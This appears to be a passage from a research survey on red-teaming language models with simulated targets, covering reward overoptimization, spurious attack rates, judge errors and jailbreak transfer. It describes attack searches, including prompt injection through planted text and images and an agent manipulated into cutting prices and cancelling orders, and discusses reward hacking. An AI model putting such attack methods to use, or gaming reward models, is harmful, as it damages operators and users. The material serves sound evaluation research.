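Finally, the target changes while the simulator stays the same. Developers fix the attacks they know about, so an old simulator tends to be too easy to break with those attacks. It is too hard to break wherever an update has introduced a new fault. Small changes to the target can have wide effects. When Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 1,000 answers from another model, its answers to other prompts also shifted. Changing only the settings can alter a model's behavior too. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of their questions with reasoning on and refused it outright with reasoning off.

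## Why search finds the simulator's errors

Model exploitation, in which a planner favours candidates that look good only because the simulator is wrong, has two causes. The first cause is selection. When a planner compares many candidates, the one that scores best has probably benefited from an error. This happens even on inputs similar to the simulator's training data, and a red team can predict its effect fairly well from the simulator's measured error rates. The second cause is movement. A planner that builds each attempt on its last success drifts towards inputs unlike the training data, where the simulator's errors are larger and the measured error rates no longer apply.

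### Selection

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a problem for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come first when its error is in its favour. The effect shrinks as the true differences between the options grow. In a simulation with three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error (figures as corrected in Smith and Winkler, 2007). The shortfall is 0.54 if each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and 0.07 if the gap is three standard deviations. A planner comparing hundreds of rewordings of the same request is probably choosing among options that are almost equally good.

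Selection matters most when real attacks are rare. Suppose a planner proposes 100,000 candidates, of which 100 (0.1%) would work on the target. The simulator predicts only success or failure. It flags 80% of the real attacks and 1% of the candidates that would fail (its false alarm rate), so it classifies about 99% of all candidates correctly. The planner gets 80 real attacks and 999 false alarms (1% of 99,900). Of the 1,079 attacks that succeed on the simulator, 7.4% are real, so the spurious rate is 92.6%.

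If p is the share of candidates that are real attacks, s the share of those that the simulator flags, and f the false alarm rate, then

share of simulated successes that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the simulator flagged every real attack, the share of its successes that are real would rise only from 7.4% to 9.1%, while cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 44%. The share also depends on the target. If a developer makes the target ten times harder to attack, so that only 10 of the 100,000 candidates work, less than 1% of the same simulator's successes are real. A high spurious rate may therefore mean that the simulator is poor or that the target is robust.

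The simulator in this example would still save a lot of work. The red team would find 80 real attacks with 1,079 replays, instead of the roughly 80,000 needed if it replayed candidates at random. Hu and colleagues' five-out-of-five rule would also remove most of the lucky draws before replay. The rule would not help where the simulator has learned something false about the target, because the simulator would give the same wrong answer all five times.

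Many simulators return a score, which lets the planner rank its candidates. Suppose that each simulated score is the candidate's true merit plus an independent error, and that merit and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning candidate has an expected simulated score of about 4.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true merit behind such a score. When both means are zero, it is

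expected merit = score × Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so merit and error each contribute 2.29, half of the winning score. If the standard deviation of the errors were halved, they would make up a fifth of the score.

To turn this into a spurious rate, suppose an attack works on the target if its merit is at least 3, and the planner counts it as a success if its simulated score is at least 3. The winner among 1,000 candidates nearly always passes in simulation, but it works on the target only about 17% of the time. More search helps, since the winner among a million candidates has an expected merit of 3.44 and works about 73% of the time. As Gao and colleagues point out, if this kind of noise were the only problem, the true merit would keep rising with the simulated score.

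That result depends on the errors being normally distributed, and such errors are almost never very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied other error distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They proved that how strongly the law applies depends on how often extreme errors occur. If extreme errors are common enough, they account for most of the highest scores, and optimising further becomes useless or even harmful.

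*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that such errors can defeat the common safeguard of penalising a policy for departing from its starting point. A policy can stay close to that point and still collect a huge false reward from a few very rare actions. The paper notes that a bounded reward prevents this. A judge's score between 0 and 1 is bounded, so no single error can be huge, but many false successes may share the top score.

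A simulator's errors do the most damage when they raise the scores of the candidates the search selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a measure that scores every output too high by the same amount. The measure still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. A simulator with this kind of error would let some weak attacks pass as successes, but the attack the planner ranked highest would still be the best one.

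*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured the effect of selection in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidates grew, the system increasingly chose ones whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

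### Movement

In both worked examples, the planner writes all its candidates in advance. Most planners instead revise their attempts in response to what the simulator returns, and each revision can take the attempts further from the simulator's training data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes the result in robotics, where the optimiser finds situations in which the model is "erroneously optimistic". *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between selection and movement to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes movement as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a model may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it long after extra length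 has stopped helping.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe an optimiser doing this in a level of the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which an agent moved at random. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second network, the simulator, to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the simulator, using an evolutionary algorithm that favoured the variants that survived longest, and tested it in the real game.

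In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move to make it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can easily find situations far from the training data, where the simulator is wrong. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which gave it much more to manipulate than the picture on the screen. A planner that uses a simulator's gradient has a similar advantage.

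To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the simulator's predictions have the amount of randomness it learned from the recordings. The predictions become more random as the temperature rises. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
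|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the end of the simulated game but did no better than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller solved the level comfortably on average, though its results varied widely. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that the controller learned less.

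The scores in the low-temperature rows depend on more than the controller's movement. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored well without searching for an error. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that the controller learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

Raising the temperature of a simulated chatbot would probably make it too easy to attack. In Doom, more randomness made the simulation harder because the rare event was the fireball, which hurt the controller. In red teaming, the rare event is the harmful reply that the planner is searching for, and more randomness would tend to produce it more often.

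### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows as optimisation increases. They studied the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and resembles a simulator that predicts only the judge's score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest.

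They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the optimised policy with the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants that depend on the method and on the small reward model's size and training data. The true reward rises, then falls as the β term comes to dominate, while the small model's score keeps rising.

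For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at 0.83 with about 43 candidates, then falls to 0.66 with 1,000 candidates and 0.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They connect α with selection and β mainly with movement, since selection on normally distributed noise cannot make the true reward fall. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not separate the two causes. On this interpretation, and under some simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation reduces the damage from movement but not from selection. A penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping earlier.

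Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers barely changed the gap between predicted and true reward, which suggests that a more capable planner does not necessarily exploit errors more. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their law may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their models could not do. Today's attackers are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they used, so the finding about language model size may no longer hold.

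Later studies found similar curves in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern in models whose reward comes from a rubric, or marking scheme. On medical questions unlike the training questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in its place rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

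The true reward need not fall, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possibilities: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

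√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. They then tested the effect of M, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true reward and training models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. For each trained model they found the number of candidates that gave the highest true reward. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak followed √log M closely. That is a slow return on data, since a 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by only 40%.

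Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log M. In best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the number of candidates, n, can grow at most about in proportion to the amount of data, M. If simulators of language models behave the same way, a red team that doubles its records of the target could search up to about twice as many candidates before the extra search became useless or harmful, but it should expect only slightly better attacks. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles of reward models can reduce the harm from over-optimisation.

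### When two models rank plans in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation for simulators that change only the transitions and leave the reward alone. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π when the transitions follow model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

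J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

These policies rank in opposite orders on the two models, which the paper calls a value inversion. The clumsy poem example contains one. On the simulator, the patient plan is worth 0.82 and the blunt plan 0.58. On the target, the patient plan's second reply scores only 0.1, so the plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the blunt plan is still worth 0.58 there, a planner that relies on the simulator will choose the worse plan.

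An inversion is different from a spurious attack. The simulator may rank two attacks in the wrong order even though both work on the target. A simulator that overrates every attack by the same amount produces spurious attacks without any inversion.

The paper's main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only by small changes in the probabilities of its actions. On such a set, two transition models must have an inversion unless they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is true even if the set includes only policies that are close to optimal, so a planner cannot avoid inversions by ignoring bad policies.

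By the theorem, a simulator that ranks policies differently from the target must reverse the order of at least one pair. Its errors can't consist only of giving equal values to policies that have different values on the target.

At each policy, the gradient of J points in the direction of fastest improvement, and the simulator and the target each have their own gradient. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its simulated value and lowers its real value, which produces an inversion. Avoiding inversions would require the gradients to point the same way throughout the region, and the paper proves that the simulator and the target would then rank all policies identically.

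For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and its gradient is (3, 1) on the simulator and (1, 3) on the target. Raising the first number by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the simulated value by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the real value by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the policies before and after this change form an inversion. But a planner that follows the simulator's gradient would not make this change, and so would miss the inversion. It might instead raise the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, which improves the simulated value by 1.0 and the real value by 0.6.

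The theorem therefore does not establish how often a search finds an inversion, or how much real value the planner loses when it does. The paper describes small, rare inversions as unlikely to matter much for safety, and it derives a planning horizon within which no inversion can exceed a chosen size. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. The theorem does not guarantee an inversion for a planner that picks from a fixed list of attacks.

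*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much more often exploitable errors exist than get exploited. The researchers optimised imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and increased the pressure step by step. Across 30,400 data points, more optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. The same theorem applies to reward functions with different rankings, so inversions were almost certainly available in far more cases. The 19.3% figure does not apply to red teaming, because the errors were in the reward and the researchers generated the rewards at random.

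For a red team, the direction in which the planner moves from the training data matters as well as the distance. Farther away, false alarms may be much more common, but so may real attacks. Suppose the false alarm rate in the first worked example rises from 1% to 20%. If nothing else changes, the share of simulated successes that are real drops from 7.4% to 0.4%. If the planner has also reached inputs where 10% of candidates are real attacks, the share rises to 31%. The simulated scores could look the same in both cases, so the red team has to replay some of the attacks on the real target to tell which case it is in.

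## How to tell a simulator error from a real weakness

A failed replay on the real target suggests that the simulator was wrong, and a successful one suggests a real weakness, but either result can have other causes. The target may refuse by chance, the judge may score a reply incorrectly, or the testing software may cut a message short. A red team has to rule these out before it can tell how much to trust its simulator.

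### Calculating the spurious rate

Suppose a red team replays n attacks that succeeded on the simulator. Let yᵢ be 1 if attack i works on the target and 0 if it fails. Then

spurious rate = (1/n) Σ (1 − yᵢ)

A team that can't replay every attack on the real target should replay a random sample, because the highest-scoring attacks may fail more or less often than the rest.

To replay an attack, the team first fixes the versions and settings of both models, including any hidden instructions and filters around the target. It then reruns the attack on the simulator to measure how often it works, since it may have succeeded by luck during the search. Next, the team opens a new conversation with the target and sends the attacker's messages in their original order, letting the target write its own replies. It repeats this several times, and then a judge that wasn't used in the search scores both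 models' replies.

For attacks with several messages, two shortcuts fail to show whether the whole plan found in simulation works on the target. In one, the team pastes the simulator's replies into the conversation and sends the target only the last message. In the other, the team lets the planner adapt its messages to the target's answers, as Guo and colleagues did.

Most red-teaming papers report an attack success rate instead of a spurious rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of goals an attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that work. Suppose one planner finds simulated successes for 60 of 100 goals, and 45 of them fail when replayed on the target. Another finds simulated successes for 20 of the goals, and 5 fail. Both reach 15 goals on the target, so their attack success rates are the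 same, but 75% of the first planner's simulated successes are spurious, compared with 25% of the second's.

### Weaknesses the simulator hides

Replaying simulated successes can't reveal the real attacks that fail on the simulator. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SimFusion*, where they tested self-driving software with a fast, crude simulator and a slow, detailed one. They consider a failure that occurs only in the detailed simulator more serious than one that occurs only in the crude one. To look for the more serious kind, they took a sample of tests the software had passed in the crude simulator and ran them in the detailed one. The software failed 20% of them in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario, even though a trained classifier had predicted the two simulators would agree on these tests.

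Checking only a test's positive results makes the test look better at detecting disease than it is, and worse at clearing healthy people (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Statistical corrections for this bias are inadequate when a study contains few missed cases.

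Red teams are likely to have this difficulty. In the earlier example with 100,000 candidates, the simulator rejected 98,921, including 20 of the 100 real attacks. If the red team replayed 1,000 of the rejected candidates at random, it would have an 82% chance of finding none of the 20. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of the rejected candidates are real attacks, so the simulator could still have missed almost 300, far more than the 80 it found. It would be more efficient to replay mostly candidates that narrowly failed in simulation or that work on other models, and then weight the results to account for how often the team sampled each kind.

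### Random replies

A single replay is a poor test of an attack that works only some of the time. Counting an attack as real if it ever works has the opposite problem, because almost anything will work eventually. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p, as

1 − (1 − p)^K

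With p at 1%, this rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule, which counts an attack only if the judge returns a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered measured success by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. But this rule can also mislead, because an attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing all ten independent trials. It is better to report how often each attack works, such as in 7 of 10 replays, and to choose in advance the success rate at which an attack counts as real.

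The team should calculate the same rate on the simulator. Suppose a set of attacks works in 80% of fresh simulated replies but only 25% of replays on the real target. Even with a perfect simulator, 20% of replays would fail by chance. The difference between the two models accounts for the other 55 percentage points of the 75% failure rate.

Software testers have a similar problem with "flaky" tests, whose results change between identical runs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that simulated driving tests have few remedies for flakiness beyond discarding the flaky tests. Red teams shouldn't discard unreliable attacks, since an attack that works 30% of the time still exposes a serious weakness if users can keep trying.

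### Mistakes by the judge

In the experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, the attacks looked unreliable because the judge's verdicts varied randomly. When the researchers removed that randomness, the fall in success between one verdict and ten disappeared.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks and plain harmful requests, all of which an automated judge had marked as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. These figures overstate the judges' general error rate, because the sample leaves out the obvious refusals that the first judge had already cleared. But a planner that searches for high scores will tend to collect these difficult replies. In one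 comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

If the judge wrongly marks a harmless simulated reply as harmful during the search, the attack will probably fail on replay and count as spurious, even though the simulator may have predicted the target's reply perfectly. If the judge makes the same mistake on replay, the attack counts as a real weakness when there is none. Using the search judge again for the replays therefore tends to understate the spurious rate, because the judge may repeat its mistakes.

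If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it clears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 40% of replays as successful, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a true success rate of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%, so the share of replays that fail is 71% rather than 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the result by five percentage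 points.

The team also needs to measure the judge's error rates separately on the simulator and the target. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, yet give measured rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A red team that saw such a gap between its simulator and its target would mistake the judge's errors for the simulator's. To estimate the judge's error rates, people need to label a sample of replies from each model, including some that the judge marked as harmless.

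### Requests that need no attack

Some attacks work on replay because the target would have answered the plain request anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Models in that study had answered 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers then sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times with a setting that made its replies very random. The judge marked at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier study had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

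Nguyen and colleagues did a similar test with 50 clearly harmful requests. The same Llama model answered none of them when each was sent once. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary setting, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder check, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted at least one success for every request, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

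Requests that succeed without an attack tend to work on both the simulator and the target, so they lower the spurious rate, but the red team learns nothing about its attacks from them. The team should send the plain request as many times as the attack and check that the attack works more often. For example, if the target calls every poem a masterpiece, that is a fault worth reporting, but it wasn't caused by an attack that adds a story about a grandmother's birthday.

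### Invalid inputs

An attack may also be impossible to carry out in practice. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues studied this problem in an aircraft autopilot and a system that manages network traffic (*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, 2023). They call a failure spurious if the test broke the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. For example, the autopilot has to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds, which no autopilot could do if the pilot kept the nose down and the engine near idle for the first 300.

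Jodat and colleagues generated many tests, using learned models to predict some of the results, and derived simple rules describing inputs that always led to failure. They checked the 56 rules for the autopilot against the aircraft's handbook and confirmed that 47 described invalid tests. They couldn't decide whether the other nine described invalid tests or real faults. A network engineer approved all seven rules for the traffic system, including one about a combination of traffic types that the engineer could not have worked out from experience.

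This meaning of "spurious" differs from the one used for simulated attacks. These failures really happen when someone runs the test, so replay can't detect them. In red teaming, an attack might depend on editing the target's hidden instructions, which the team's test software allows but the public product does not. The attack would work on every replay, but users couldn't exploit it. Other invalid attacks, such as a message longer than the product accepts, fail on replay. The team should define what a real attacker can send before the search begins, reject anything else, and count the rejected attacks separately from the simulator's errors.

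### Faulty tests and changed targets

Faults in the testing software can look just like the behaviour of a model. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, describes a simulated investment firm built to test whether an AI agent would email people who had not agreed to marketing. In pilot runs, the software returned wrong results without any error message, in four ways:

- A search in an unfamiliar format returned no contacts, as if nobody matched.
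- A search with a misspelled field name returned the whole database.
- Every client's portfolio had the same plausible figures, so the agent could not notice its own mistakes.
- Broad searches returned only the fifty contacts whose records were most in order, so the agent could not reach the people it was not allowed to email.

The last fault made the agent look safer than it was. No test failed because of it, and Voroshilov found it only by looking for ways the software might be protecting the agent. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and Voroshilov discarded another 45. The analysis also mistakenly counted blocked emails as sent at first, and one table left out a category of violation and showed zeros for something that had happened in 17 of 20 runs. Voroshilov now runs a script with fifteen checks before each experiment.

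A replay can go wrong in similar ways. If the connection times out and the software records an empty reply, the judge may treat it as a refusal, and a real weakness will count as spurious. The team should record such errors separately. It should also run some known working attacks and some harmless prompts through the whole system to check that the results are as expected.

Repeating these checks at the start and end of the replays also helps detect whether the target has changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that companies often update or withdraw their models without notice. If the known attacks stop working halfway through, the later failures are weak evidence of how accurate the simulator was when the team built it.

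### An experiment to measure what search adds

Even a carefully measured spurious rate doesn't show how much the search contributes to it, because a simulator may be wrong about high-scoring prompts whether or not a planner searched for them. No published study appears to have separated the effect of the search from the errors the simulator would make anyway for a simulated language model, but chemists have tried something similar with drug molecules.

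Renz and colleagues searched for molecules that a classifier scored as likely to be biologically active. As the search continued, the scores from a second classifier, trained on different data, fell further behind the first classifier's scores, so they concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the first classifier. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, then scored molecules that had not come from any search. Among these, the two classifiers already differed by about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the molecules that the first one scored highest. This difference was enough to explain the gap that Renz and colleagues found, though Langevin and colleagues say that the search may still have exploited errors. The datasets were small, with fewer than 850 molecules each, and the second classifier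 was only a substitute for a laboratory test.

A red team could run a better version, because it can replay its attacks on the real target. First, an attacker model would write a large pool of prompts without feedback from the simulator. A planner would then start from the same pool and search for attacks on the same goals, with budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 simulator queries per goal. The team would rescore every prompt on fresh simulated replies and select searched and unsearched prompts with equal scores. Finally, it would replay both groups on the real target in random order, and a held-out judge would score the replies without seeing the group labels.

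Suppose the team selects prompts that work in 80% to 90% of simulated replies. It takes 200 unsearched prompts and 200 from each search budget, with at most one prompt per goal in each group so that near-copies don't count as separate evidence. It replays each prompt ten times and counts it as a real attack if it works at least five times. In these invented results, 55% of the unsearched prompts are spurious.

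| Simulator queries per goal | Spurious rate of searched prompts | Gap from unsearched prompts | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 1 point | −9 to 11 |
| 100 | 63% | 8 points | −2 to 18 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 20 points | 11 to 29 |

If s and u are the spurious rates of the searched and unsearched prompts, and each group has n prompts, the approximate interval is

(s − u) ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n + u(1 − u)/n)

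For the last row, this is 0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.00094 + 0.00124), or 0.20 ± 0.09. The search added about 20 points to the spurious rate, and the other 55 would have been there without it. The result for 100 queries is unclear because the interval includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, the team would need about 590 prompts in each group. The example as it stands uses 8,000 target replies, less than half the number in each of Jao and Lampinen's comparisons.

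The selection effect applies to both groups, because the team chose the unsearched prompts for their high scores too. The gap should therefore mostly reflect movement away from familiar inputs. The team can check this with a planner that picks the highest-scoring prompts from the original pool without revising them. Its gap should stay close to zero at every budget.

The comparison works only where the scores of searched and unsearched prompts overlap. With a large budget, a planner may find many prompts that score higher in simulation than any unsearched prompt. The team can still measure the spurious rate of these prompts, but it can't tell how much of that rate the search caused unless it writes enough unsearched prompts that some score as high.

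## How often attacks found in simulation work on the real target

No published study appears to report what share of the attacks a planner finds on a simulated language model fail on the real one, but researchers have measured related quantities. In one experiment, a planner searched for attacks on a simulator and then replayed them on the target, but the results count only the attacks that worked on the target. Other researchers tried attacks made for one language model on another, or replayed ordinary plans, such as shopping trips, that AI agents had made in a text simulator.

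Many of these studies give a transfer rate, the share of attacks made for one model that also work on another. If every attack succeeded on the first model, the spurious rate is 100% minus the transfer rate. Usually some attacks failed on the first model, so this formula no longer holds. Suppose a red team tries 100 prompts on both a substitute model and the target. Fifty succeed on the substitute and 30 on the target, so the transfer rate is 30%. If all 30 are among the 50 that worked on the substitute, the other 20 failed on the target and the spurious rate is 40%. If only ten are, 40 of the 50 failed on the target and the spurious rate is 80%.

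The two success rates still put limits on the spurious rate. If S is the share of attacks that succeed on the simulator, and T is the share of the same attacks that succeed on the target, then

1 − T/S ≤ spurious rate ≤ (1 − T)/S

A lower limit below 0% counts as 0%, and an upper limit above 100% counts as 100%. If every attack succeeds on the simulator, S is 1 and both limits equal the exact rate, 1 − T.

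### A search on a simulated target

*MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole procedure. Its target is an assistant that looks up documents, reads images and chooses which tools to use. GPT-5 mini simulated the target while a tree search revised each attack, with 24 simulated attempts per case (16 for attacks hidden in images). The system could then send the real target at most eight queries (five for images), and an attack counted only if it worked on the real target.

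By this standard, it succeeded in 97% of 100 cases where the goal was to make the assistant misuse its tools, 76% of 25 cases with instructions hidden in images, 47% of 100 cases with instructions planted in retrieved text, and 31% of 100 direct requests.

These are attack success rates, and without the number of simulated successes they can't be turned into spurious rates.

Singh and colleagues warn that success in simulation may greatly overstate success on the target when the simulator is a different model. They add that some attacks fail when replayed on the target even if the simulator is the same model, partly because providers don't run a model in exactly the same way every time.

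Searching on a simulator did fairly well compared with methods that query the target directly. On direct requests, the other methods succeeded in 0% to 24% of cases. On planted text they did better than MIRROR, succeeding in 58% to 79% of cases, but three of these five methods mostly repeated attacks already in a public collection. The other methods also did better on a second target, a security assistant that must answer in a fixed format, though this test had only 37 cases. Singh and colleagues name the simulator's accuracy as one of the likely reasons. MIRROR also draws on a library of more than 36,000 successful attacks, and the experiments don't separate the library's contribution from the simulator's.

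*Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) describes a system that trains a local copy of the target on harmless data, searches for attacks on the copy, and sends only the finished attacks to the target.

Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. An attack refined in simulation can therefore work on a real system that the attacker knows only in part. But this was a single system, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how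 many attacks that worked in simulation failed on it.

### Attacks made for a substitute model

Angell and colleagues ran the largest of the transfer experiments. They applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each of their 20 models. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1. They defined an attack's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies, and counted it as a success on another model if at least one of that model's ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

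They then tested how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on another, for all 380 ordered pairs of models. They measured the probability that a random attack that works on the target was stronger on the substitute than a random attack that fails, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When two models represented harmless prompts similarly, strength on one never predicted success on the other poorly. When the models were dissimilar, it sometimes predicted success well and sometimes poorly. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

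This measure depends only on the order in which the substitute ranks the attacks, so it is neither a transfer rate nor a spurious rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attacks succeed on the substitute and 50 work on the target. If those 50 are the ones the substitute ranks highest, the measure equals 1, a perfect score, even though 90% of the simulated successes are spurious. The substitute would still be very useful to a red team that replays the highest-ranked attacks first.

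Angell and colleagues also average the two directions of each pair, which hides a difference between them. An attack that beats a well-defended model will often beat a weaker one, but the reverse is less likely. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions it hadn't trained against, the attacks transferred up to nearly twice as often to earlier models. A red team usually faces the harder direction, because its substitute tends to be smaller and easier to attack than its target.

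In their distillation experiments, Angell and colleagues use a measure much closer to the spurious rate. They keep only the attacks whose strength on the substitute exceeds a threshold, which they vary from 0.5 to 0.9, and average each attack's best score across ten replies from the target. This measure has the right denominator because it excludes attacks that failed on the substitute, but counting only the best reply is generous to the attacks.

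On this measure, distillation improved transfer in all three pairs of models tested, especially for the strongest attacks. It also helped in every gradient-based search run on a substitute. A planner can therefore benefit from a better imitation of the target, even if the training data contain none of the target's replies to harmful requests.

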